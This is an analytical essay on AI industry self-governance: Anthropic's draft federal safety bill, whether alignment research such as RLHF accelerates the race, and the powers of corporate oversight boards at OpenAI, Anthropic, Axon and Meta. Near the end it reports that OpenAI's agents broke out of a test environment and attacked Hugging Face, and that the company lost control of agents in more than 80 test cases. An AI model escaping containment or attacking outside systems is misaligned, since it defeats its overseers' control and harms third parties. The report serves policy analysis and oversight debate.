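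On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing lawmakers a draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* set out its main terms:

- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.
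- The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control.
- The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court in Washington, DC, to suspend the model. No other federal agency or official could suspend its development, release or internal use.
- Evaluators registered with the department would assess companies and their models. Companies could pay them if the payment did not depend on the result.
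- Federal law would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

Wiblin, the podcast host who interviewed Shah, argued that this power to halt training would be very hard to use. The Commerce Secretary would have to approve the case personally, explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and prove that nothing less restrictive would work. The judge would decide without deferring to the department. An order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove its case again to renew it. Wiblin was unsure whether even a credible 10% chance of human extinction in the next year would count as imminent.

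Whether the bill would have narrowed the power to halt training depends on whose power is meant. The bill would have created a federal procedure designed for catastrophic AI risk, covering internal use as well as release. Wiblin accepts that the White House would have kept other tools, such as export controls. It had already used export controls to cut off access to two Anthropic models from 12 June to 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

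The states had more to lose. The draft listed their power to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but it did not connect that clause to the part that overrides state law, so the states would have kept the power. Wiblin thought the clause made sense only if the drafters meant to take that power away, in which case California could not have gone to court to stop a company from endangering its residents.

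Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, collected other reactions. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading companies had offered. But he judged it weaker than that summer's FRONTIER Act, a House bill, mainly because it gave the government less power to make rules and shut down models in an emergency. He also objected that the government would not license the evaluators, who would compete to offer companies the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Anthropic's own framework had suggested exploring licences and assigning highly rated evaluators at random. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that by Anthropic's June standard the bill should not have overridden state law at all.

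Bullock also gave the best defence of the weaker powers, that a president who disliked a particular company could abuse stronger ones. Wiblin thought this fear reasonable, given how hostile parts of the Trump administration had been to Anthropic. To address it, he would leave the power with the states, or at least let state attorneys general petition the same court.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft turned the June proposals into legislative language for discussion and did not include everything the company wanted. The damage threshold came from California law. He defended a meaningful standard of proof in court, but said the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used when it's needed". He promised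 to reconsider the threshold, look for ways to stop companies choosing lenient evaluators, and leave states a role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a company's ability to shut down its models. Wiblin replied that states still could not halt training themselves, and that Anthropic's answer remained "one agency, one court, and only once the threat is imminent".

The episode fits the ethics-washing argument only in part. Anthropic, which has a reputation for caution, offered Congress a milder bill than one already before it. But Anthropic's draft would have imposed legal duties on the company, and critics could judge the draft against its public commitments. Within days of the leak, Cimino promised changes. In November, Amodei wrote that any federal bill should be primarily "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that states should be free to go further "in most areas". This leaves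 open whether a state could order a company to stop training a model.

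## The case that alignment research speeds up the race

Some critics of alignment research worry that its success could speed up AI development, a different concern from the ethics-washing charge that company bodies achieve too little. A model that reliably does what people ask is safer in some ways, but it is also easier to sell. Alignment research could speed up development by improving products, by giving companies a reputation that attracts staff and reassures the public, or by allowing earlier releases. The evidence differs for each.

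### Better products

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the clearest example of an alignment method that also improved a product. Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next word of a web page, which is a different task from following instructions helpfully and safely. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI's alignment team retrained GPT-3, the company's large language model at the time, in three steps:

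1. Contractors wrote examples of good answers to requests, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer.
3. The reward model scored the first model's answers to new requests, and further training pushed the first model towards answers with higher scores.

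The researchers called the result InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should use only the information supplied, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3. Retraining the largest model took less than 2% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3. The researchers concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was then more cost-effective than training larger models. Even a company interested only in sales therefore had a reason to spend more on alignment.

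The small model's answers came closer than GPT-3's to what people had asked for, though it had not become more capable. RLHF at first lowered the models' scores on some standard tests of reading and translation. The researchers called such losses an "alignment tax" and worked to reduce them, because companies might not adopt a method that made their models much worse. The alignment methods most likely to spread are therefore those that businesses lose least by adopting, and some of them will also make money.

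The InstructGPT paper warned that making models better at following instructions also makes them easier to misuse. When the researchers told the models to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT's output was more toxic than that of a GPT-3 model of the same size.

OpenAI used RLHF again in ChatGPT, released in November 2022. Paul Christiano, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, defended his work on the method in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that chatbots would have become useful products anyway, that training a model to imitate good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that others would eventually have developed RLHF. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of new investment, partly by setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft,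 and he attributed most of this to RLHF.

Habryka estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2–5%. Christiano was willing to accept that figure. Habryka expected the extra money to matter perhaps three to five times as much as other AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards AGI. Christiano guessed, without having thought about it much, that AI progress would have been one to four weeks slower if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. That estimate covers the whole release, so RLHF's share of the delay would be smaller.

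There is little direct evidence of how much RLHF itself contributed. OpenAI released one model trained on highly rated answers and a later one trained with RLHF. Christiano judged the difference between them modest, though OpenAI may have changed other things too. Habryka pointed to the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023, which he called "economically unviable". It had become notorious for its hostility to users. An outside observer had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. If so, RLHF may have made the difference between a chatbot a company could sell and one it could not.

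Another commenter objected that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had done no good either. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters a lot. That is a fair answer, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit. If chatbots were coming anyway, the acceleration was smaller, but not zero.

### Recruits and reputation

Safety work can also strengthen a company that builds frontier models, as in Amodei's race to the top, in which good practices win recruits. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates. The company needs people to build its models as well as people to make them safe. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a $30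 trillion market.

The effect on the whole industry depends on what the recruits would otherwise have done. Anthropic increases the total amount of AI work if it hires engineers who would have stayed out of the industry but join because it seems responsible, whereas hiring engineers who would have gone to OpenAI moves work from one frontier company to another. Amodei's story is about candidates who turned down other companies, so most of them would probably have worked on AI anyway.

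A company's reputation for safety can also affect how its own staff see the race. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and publicly warned that neither company was acting responsibly. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), he said that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would be as responsible. If he is right, Anthropic staff's confidence in their company's caution gives them a reason to hurry.

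It is harder to show that safety teams reassure the public. Nolan reports that executives at both companies have denied that safety and capability inherently conflict. They argue that more powerful models usually seem to follow users' intentions better, although their failures can be more severe. A respected safety team makes that argument more believable. But safety staff also helped to alarm the public in 2026, when two of Anthropic's senior safety researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly confirmed parts of Coxon's warning. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop*.

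### Earlier releases

Safety work can also bring releases forward, so a lower risk per release may not mean a lower risk per year. The numbers in this table are illustrative, on the assumption that all releases in the same row have the same chance of a serious failure, p, and that failures are independent. With n releases in a year, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Risk per release | Releases per year | Risk per year |
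|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | about 3% |
| 1% | 6 | about 5.9% |
| 0.5% | 3 | about 1.5% |
| 0.5% | 6 | about 3% |
| 0.5% | 9 | about 4.4% |

If alignment research halves the risk per release and a company still releases three models a year, the yearly risk also halves. At six releases a year, the risk returns to its original level, and at nine, the public faces more risk than it did before the research.

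Whether alignment research speeds up the race depends on whether something other than safety work limits the pace of releases. If a shortage of computing power holds a company to three releases, better safety work only reduces the risk, but if a finished model is waiting for safeguards, faster safety work brings its release forward. Anthropic's delayed Mythos-class models were waiting for safeguards, so faster work would have put them on sale earlier with the same protection.

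Assuming a fixed risk per release probably understates the risk from a company that releases models quickly. Newer models are more capable, so their failures can do more damage, and researchers have less time to study each one. A model is the company's newest for an average of four months if there are three releases a year, but only two months if there are six. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar point about AI development in general: if progress is twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use AI systems at any given level of capability before better ones replace them. Fierce competition also gives companies a reason to move people and AI labour from safety to capability. A company that doubled its pace might therefore struggle to keep the risk per release at 0.5%. On the other hand, six small upgrades might each be safer than three large ones, and a company can learn from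 how people use each release.

### Why competitors might use up the gain

People often take more risks when each risk becomes smaller, which economists call risk compensation. *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance*, by the research group Modeling Cooperation, imagines a breakthrough that makes many AI systems cheap to align. Companies everywhere learn of it, but a few years later the systems they deploy are as risky as before. The web app is based on a model by Robert Trager and others in which developers trade safety against performance, so they can use a safety breakthrough to improve performance instead of safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studied competition between states and found that risk compensation could offset or even reverse the benefit of safer technology.

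Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, calculated how far two competing companies would push a dangerous technology. In their model, a company's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Development also risks a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits, and this risk disappears once both stop developing. A company continues while the proportional gain in profit from further development is greater than the added risk of losing everything. If the technology becomes less dangerous at every level of development, the companies stop later.

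In one of the paper's examples, the rate of disaster starts at λ₀ and grows exponentially, at rate κ, as the technology advances. While the companies are level, further development raises profits at a constant rate g. If each company can see immediately when the other stops, neither will go beyond the level T = (1/κ) ln(g/λ₀). The plotted values include κ = 0.4, λ₀ = 0.2 and a combination of other values that makes g equal to 0.8, which together put the limit at about 3.5 units of development. Halving λ₀ to 0.1 raises the limit to about 5.2.

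Whether or not the technology is made safer, the companies reach their limit when the rate of disaster is 0.8, because another step is then no longer worthwhile. They take longer to get there with the safer technology, and the total chance of disaster on the way, 1 − e^(−(g − λ₀)/κ), rises from about 78% to about 83%. In this example, making the technology half as dangerous at every level makes a disaster slightly more likely, because the companies take the technology further. The values are not estimates of the risk from AI, and the model leaves out regulators.

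The model also assumes that companies know how dangerous their technology is, but real companies learn this partly from alignment researchers. By the same reasoning, a company that discovers its AI systems are more dangerous than it thought should stop sooner. Research that detects misbehaviour may therefore slow the race, while research that prevents it lets the race run further. Many alignment groups do both kinds of research.

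Even companies that want to stop need to be able to see whether their rivals have stopped. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if news of a stop travels too slowly, it is possible that neither company ever stops, in which case disaster is certain.

Governments can also limit the pace from outside, as the US government did case by case in mid-2026. It placed export controls on two Anthropic models. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials judged its abilities similar to those that had led to the controls. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter calling for a better approach and stating that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress".

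### Whether to leave

If safety work inside companies helps speed up the race, people who care about safety have to decide whether to continue it. Three researchers gave different answers within about a month.

Coxon left the industry. He was 27 and had worked at the two companies for three years, but at Anthropic for only four months. He told Axios that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value. That makes his warning more credible, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he complained that the safety work at both companies was inadequate given the pressure on them, though he did not dismiss it as fake. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals, but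 that he expected the race to force companies to cut corners.

Coxon's main objection was to solving alignment in a hurry. Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) quotes him as writing that trying to "speedrun alignment" should require "extraordinary confidence" that there were no better options. He also thought a private company should not make that gamble. According to Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’*, he hoped leading American companies would agree to coordinate their pace, and suggested that a temporary halt to improving capabilities might be necessary in extreme circumstances. Because he worked on pretraining, his departure reduced the labour going into capability research, unless Anthropic replaced him.

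Joe Benton, who had worked on safety, left Anthropic for METR to press for change from outside. He thought that even holding progress at its current pace, instead of the much faster pace companies wanted, could be a win. He was optimistic that people could build the technical tools for this, but he saw less political will. He also saw no legal protection for companies that agreed to slow down together, which could be prosecuted or sued under competition law. He asked the public to demand that companies disclose how fast their capabilities were improving and report safety incidents and near misses. He also wanted minimum standards for safety frameworks, with independent assessors to check compliance. If these measures worked, safety research would be less likely to speed up releases, because people outside the company could see the pace and object to it. But METR can see only what a company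 lets it see, unless the law requires more.

In an October open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio urged researchers to leave frontier companies and continue their research elsewhere. He wrote that companies' safety efforts did not slow the race enough, because they sometimes conflicted with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. His complaint was mainly that safety loses to speed, not that safety work adds speed. He came closer to the second claim in November, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, where he said that even the companies' safety staff "in some ways, are contributing to this", though he did not explain how.

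Bengio wanted researchers to consider non-profit work like that of LawZero, which he founded in Montreal in 2025 to build AI that follows human safety instructions and does not scheme. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its research. He was therefore also recruiting, and that interest is as relevant to judging his argument as a chief executive's would be. His proposal deals with part of the problem, because a non-profit with no product to sell has no release to bring forward and no shareholders to please. But if it publishes its methods, companies can use them to improve their own products, as they did with RLHF.

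The three disagreed mainly about where safety research can still help. Coxon doubted that anyone should attempt it inside a race between private companies. Bengio was confident that researchers could make AI safe if they worked without commercial pressure. Benton thought the public first needed to know what the companies were doing.

### The case for working on today's models

Bengio conceded that there were real reasons to stay, above all that company staff have "vastly more information and resources" than the public. Researchers who leave may lose access to unreleased models, their training records, and most of the computing power. They can still study released models, but may learn little about problems that the company fixed during training.

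Amodei argues that this access is worth much more now than it was a few years ago. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compared studying their alignment risks to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. He thinks researchers could greatly reduce the danger if slowing down gave them even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability.

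The comparison with bacteria goes too far, since OpenAI developed InstructGPT on a model that was already old by 2023. Amodei is more convincing about the present, because researchers can study deception or attempts to evade control more directly in models that behave that way. Most of the strongest models are inside companies, so some safety researchers have a good reason to work there.

If current models are very lucrative, that is a poor reason for companies to keep up their pace, because a company that replaces its models every few months gives up most of the profit they could make. Amodei also wants companies to slow their progress, without halting it, and use the time for alignment. He argues that they could do this without sacrificing commercial advantage if they coordinated. Karpf agrees with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should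 police itself.

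## Whether boards can overrule the companies they oversee

The AI industry's ability to police itself depends partly on what happens when a company's own board tells it to stop. Since 2014, several boards have come close to doing this, and some have done it. The outcome has depended on who chose the members, who could remove them, whether the company had to obey, and how much the members knew about the company's plans.

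### DeepMind's secret board

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in January 2014 and agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the deal. Three years later The Guardian was still asking who sat on the board, and Google never published the names. In 2019 the Economist's magazine 1843 reported that a contract gave the board control of DeepMind's artificial general intelligence if the company ever built any. DeepMind's three founders reportedly sat on the board.

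Few companies would sign away such a valuable technology. But the board's power would begin only once DeepMind had succeeded in building it, so the board had no say over the research before then. Because of the secrecy, nobody outside heard about any objections its members may have made.

The founders also spent years asking Google for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that one proposal was a legal structure like those non-profits use, because the founders thought no single corporation should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks that spring. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review their research. DeepMind had lost £477 million in 2019 and needed its owner's money. The founders had demanded an ethics board as a condition of selling the company, but they had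 much less to bargain with afterward.

### Google's council and Axon's board

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. It had eight members from outside the company, including academics, a former diplomat and the head of a drone business. They were to meet four times that year and advise on subjects such as face recognition, but Google did not have to follow their advice. Within days more than 2,000 employees had signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew. On 4 April Google closed the council, which had not yet met.

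Google closed the council with a single announcement before it had the chance to disagree with the company. Its members had no contract or charter that would have made closing it difficult. The staff who signed the petition wanted a more credible council, but their protest led Google to close it.

Axon's board lasted longer and had a real disagreement with the company. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board of outside experts in 2018. It promised to consult the board but kept the right to decide. In 2019 the members recommended against putting face recognition in body cameras, and Axon publicly agreed. Face recognition was unreliable at the time, so Axon gave up less by agreeing than it might seem.

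In 2022 the members of Axon's ethics board voted 8 to 4 against a small trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced on 2 June that the company would develop such drones for use in schools, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The members had learned of the announcement in advance and pleaded with Axon to hold back. Smith paused the project on 5 June. Nine members resigned the next day, saying the company had failed to adopt the values they had tried to instill.

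This is fairly good evidence that the board constrained the company, because the vote and the announcement both have dates and the company changed its plan within three days. But many other people criticized the idea of armed drones in schools, so the board was not solely responsible. Its vote alone had not stopped Smith, who acted only after the dispute became public. The board's earlier success on face recognition did not last. In December 2025, more than three years after most of the board had left, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing the technology in Axon body cameras.

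### OpenAI's directors against its staff

OpenAI's directors had far more formal power than Axon's advisers. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015. When it set up a company in 2019 to attract investors, the non-profit's board kept control of the company. The directors chose their own successors, and no investor could remove them.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board used its control of the company to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, quotes the board's stated reason, that he was "not consistently candid". Four of the six board members voted for the dismissal. The other two were Altman and the chairman, Greg Brockman. Over the next few days more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Ilya Sutskever,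 the chief scientist, signed the letter even though he had voted to dismiss Altman. Lawyers later questioned him about it under oath (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). Altman returned within five days, and Adam D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who had voted against him to stay on the board.

OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and no court or shareholder overruled them. But a company with no staff could not have served the mission they were protecting. The employees had several reasons to back Altman, including a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The directors also explained very little at the time, and staff might have been less united if the board had published its evidence.

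The directors had also struggled to find out what the company was doing. Helen Toner, one of the four, said in 2024 that they learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the jury watched recorded testimony from Toner and another former director. According to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*, former directors and an employee described raising concerns about the company's safety processes.

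The dismissal may not have been about safety. OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review it, and in March 2024 reported the firm's conclusion that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI chose which of the firm's findings to publish. Dismissing a popular chief executive is also a harder test of a board than postponing a model, because few employees would resign over a month's delay.

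Caputo argues that teams inside AI companies will be largely ineffective at serving the public unless they are independent. The OpenAI directors were legally independent, but their decision did not stand. They depended on employees who could leave and on a company that sold them computing power.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in 2024, at first with Altman as a member. He left it that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members in late 2025 were D'Angelo, the former US Army general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman.

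The committee's legal position changed in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. Because the non-profit's assets are charitable, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could challenge the change, and they negotiated conditions before agreeing not to. The fullest version is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

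- The committee belongs to the non-profit's board. A contract with the company gives it "an effective approval right" over company actions that concern safety and security.
- It can require safeguards, and it can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- Its chair may not be a director of the company but may attend all the company's board and committee meetings. He receives everything the directors regularly receive, and anything else they get about safety.
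- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore the financial interests of shareholders.
- The non-profit's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.

These terms are much stronger than Axon's promise to consult. They also let the committee get information even if managers choose not to brief it. The memorandum can end only if both sides agree in writing, and a San Francisco court would settle disputes.

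The committee's weak point is that the non-profit's directors can change its authority, and if the change is material, they need only tell the attorney general in advance. Most of them are also directors of the company, and Bret Taylor chairs both boards. These directors must put the mission first when voting on a model's safety, then help run a business that loses money if they vote against release. The memorandum requires them to attend yearly training on their duties to each board, which the company's chief compliance officer provides with outside lawyers. The non-profit also has a financial interest in the company, because its stake pays for its charitable work. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that opposed the restructuring, that stake was worth close to $200 billion.

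The attorneys general tried to reduce the overlap. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a requirement that at least two directors, including Kolter, serve only on the non-profit's board within a year. Ten months later Kolter was still the only one who did, and Not For Private Gain complained about this. By then OpenAI had added two directors to both boards, each of whom runs a company that OpenAI's website presents as a customer.

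Shortly afterwards, in September 2026, Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board and the committee. The OpenAI Foundation gave him a non-voting observer's seat at the company, which appears to satisfy Delaware. California's wording differs slightly, referring to a "current" director of the non-profit at the time of the agreement. Christiano was an unusual choice because he had led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021 and had been one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. A day after joining, he announced that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). A company that wanted only a reassuring committee would probably have chosen someone else. But he has one vote on the committee, and his time is limited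 because he has remained an adviser to the US government.

Less is known about how the committee uses its powers. In November 2025, Kolter refused to say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, citing confidentiality, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. But at the Musk trial, he testified that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, that its requests for more data had caused other delays, and that the company had not pushed back.

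Not For Private Gain found this encouraging, but said that OpenAI had not published the contract, so outsiders could not tell which decisions counted as "safety and security". It added that the committee's members were part-time directors, that there was no public sign the committee had its own staff, and that OpenAI's safety framework, last updated in April 2025, did not mention the committee's power to stop a release. The group also could not tell whether anyone had warned the committee about earlier failures to contain OpenAI's models before July 2026, when the company's AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI assigned the committee to oversee the investigation that followed.

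The committee's most specific power, halting a release, would not have helped in that incident because the agents were still inside OpenAI's own testing. Its approval right is broader and may cover testing, depending on the contract. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and then to public release. The reviewers' conclusions "may be" overseen by the committee. The approval right is less useful if the committee sees only some of the decisions.

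The arrangement has a public official who can act on it, which the 2023 board lacked. On 16 November 2026 the California attorney general, Rob Bonta, whose office had negotiated the memorandum, sued the foundation and the company over the escaped agents. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had told his office of more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing. The two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, do not depend on the memorandum, and no court has ruled on them. Even so, the risk of being sued alongside the company it controls gives the foundation a reason to supervise it more closely.

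Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Fortune in June 2026 that OpenAI's directors are no more constrained than those of 2023. He did not expect them to do "anything crazy" soon, but argued that a governance structure has to work for decades, under unknown successors. He cited Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker, whose independent board ended up in court against the company's owner. Fortune also reported that Altman had selected the current board. That oversimplifies the selection, because the board includes D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss him, but the overlap between the boards still supports Fried's point.

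### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has power over directors, rather than over decisions as OpenAI's committee does. Anthropic created the trust in 2023 and gave it a special class of shares, Class T, which carry no right to profits. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by Anthropic, describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company and with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Anthropic chose the first trustees, who serve one-year terms and choose their successors. Under the original terms, the trust elected one of five directors, and its share was to grow to a majority as time passed and the company raised more money.

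Anthropic's trust now picks four of the company's seven directors, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, confirms that the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. Four directors would have to vote for the dismissal, and the trustees might have to replace some directors first to get those votes.

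Just before the share sale, Anthropic will issue a single Class F share to a company owned by its seven co-founders. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose, who hold three seats on a seven-member board. Each founder who remains in the holding company has one vote on how to use the share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If a simple majority decides, four people can settle any ordinary shareholder vote, however public investors vote.

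This protects the trust from investors who might want to weaken it, but it also makes the founders the people most able to do so. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by lawyers who worked on it, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* concluded that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything its shareholders disliked. The same lawyers wrote that the company and groups of long-standing large shareholders could enforce the trust agreement, but the trustees may need to resist these same parties.

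The 2026 filing makes it clearer how the trust would probably be overruled. Besides the founders' share, it creates Class E shares for other employees, who can vote only on limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the terms to mean that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, Anthropic has formally given its staff the kind of power that OpenAI's staff exercised informally in November 2023. That power could correct a serious mistake by the trustees. But if the trust tried to remove a popular chief executive for moving too fast, it would need the support of people whose wealth depends on the company's share price.

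The founders' control ends once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days, according to an October article in Fortune. Directors would then serve three-year terms, with about a third of the terms ending each year, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). That would slow a hostile takeover and leave the trust as the strongest single influence on the board. Mowshowitz thinks the trust will run Anthropic at that point, but he sees it more as a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

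The trust, which is meant to check Anthropic's founders, controls most of the board. Anthropic therefore counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and can skip some ordinary requirements. It has used this exemption to put one of those founders, Daniela Amodei, on the nominations and governance committee. She is Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister. The board also has a two-member safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

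Anthropic's directors also have a looser duty than OpenAI's. They must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and its public purpose, while OpenAI's directors may not consider shareholders' interests on safety questions. A director chosen by the trust could therefore legally vote for a risky but profitable release, and the trustees' remedy would be to replace that director.

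No public account describes a disagreement between the trust and Anthropic's managers. The trustees could approve of how the company is run, settle differences in private, or not press managers very hard. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board*, written by members of Meta's Oversight Board before the filing, calls the trust innovative but criticizes its near-total secrecy. The trust agreement was not public, and few people understood the shareholders' power to override it.

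### Meta's Oversight Board

The critics from Meta's Oversight Board can point to their own board, whose decisions are public and bind the company. Since 2020, Meta has had to carry out the board's rulings on individual Facebook and Instagram posts unless doing so would break the law. Meta must respond to the board's broader recommendations, but it can reject them.

Meta's Oversight Board can order the company to remove a post, but its recommendations are not binding. In June 2023 the board ordered Meta to take down a video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents with violence, and recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video but kept the accounts open. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful conduct. The board later criticised the company for making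 the changes hastily but could not reverse them, even though they altered the rules its members apply.

Suzanne Nossel, a member of Meta's Oversight Board, wrote in Just Security in September 2026 about what independent oversight of frontier AI "must get right". The board would be easiest to copy for disputes like its own, such as whether a chatbot should have refused a request. Each ruling would affect one answer, and the company could usually correct a mistake. But a ruling on whether to release a frontier model could cost the company billions of dollars. There might be only a few such rulings a year, and members would need to understand unpublished technical results within weeks. A company that accepts binding rulings on posts might not accept one that costs it this much.

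### What the boards have in common

| Body | Who chose the members | Who could end or weaken it | Power over the company | When it disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ethics board | Not public | Not public | Reportedly control of AGI, if DeepMind built it | No public record |
| Google's external council (2019) | Google | Google | Advice | Google closed it before it met |
| Axon's ethics board | Axon | Axon | Advice | Axon announced the drones anyway, then paused them; nine members resigned |
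| OpenAI's non-profit board (2023) | The existing directors | Nobody in law; staff and Microsoft in practice | Full control, including dismissing the chief executive | Altman returned within five days; three directors left |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The non-profit's board | The non-profit's board, after notice to California | Approval of safety decisions; can halt releases | Two formal requests for delay; no pushback, according to its chair |
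| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees, after Anthropic chose the first ones | A large majority of shareholders; founders and employees together, according to Mowshowitz | Elects and removes most directors | No public record |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta and the first co-chairs | Meta, by not renewing the funding | Binding on single posts, advisory on policy | Meta obeys rulings but rejects some recommendations |

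Companies have been most willing to give boards binding power over matters that are small or far in the future. Meta accepts orders about single posts, and Google reportedly agreed to give a board control over a technology that did not yet exist. Outside panels that could review products before they went on sale could only advise. OpenAI's directors had binding power over the whole company in 2023, but they lost it less than a week after using it against management.

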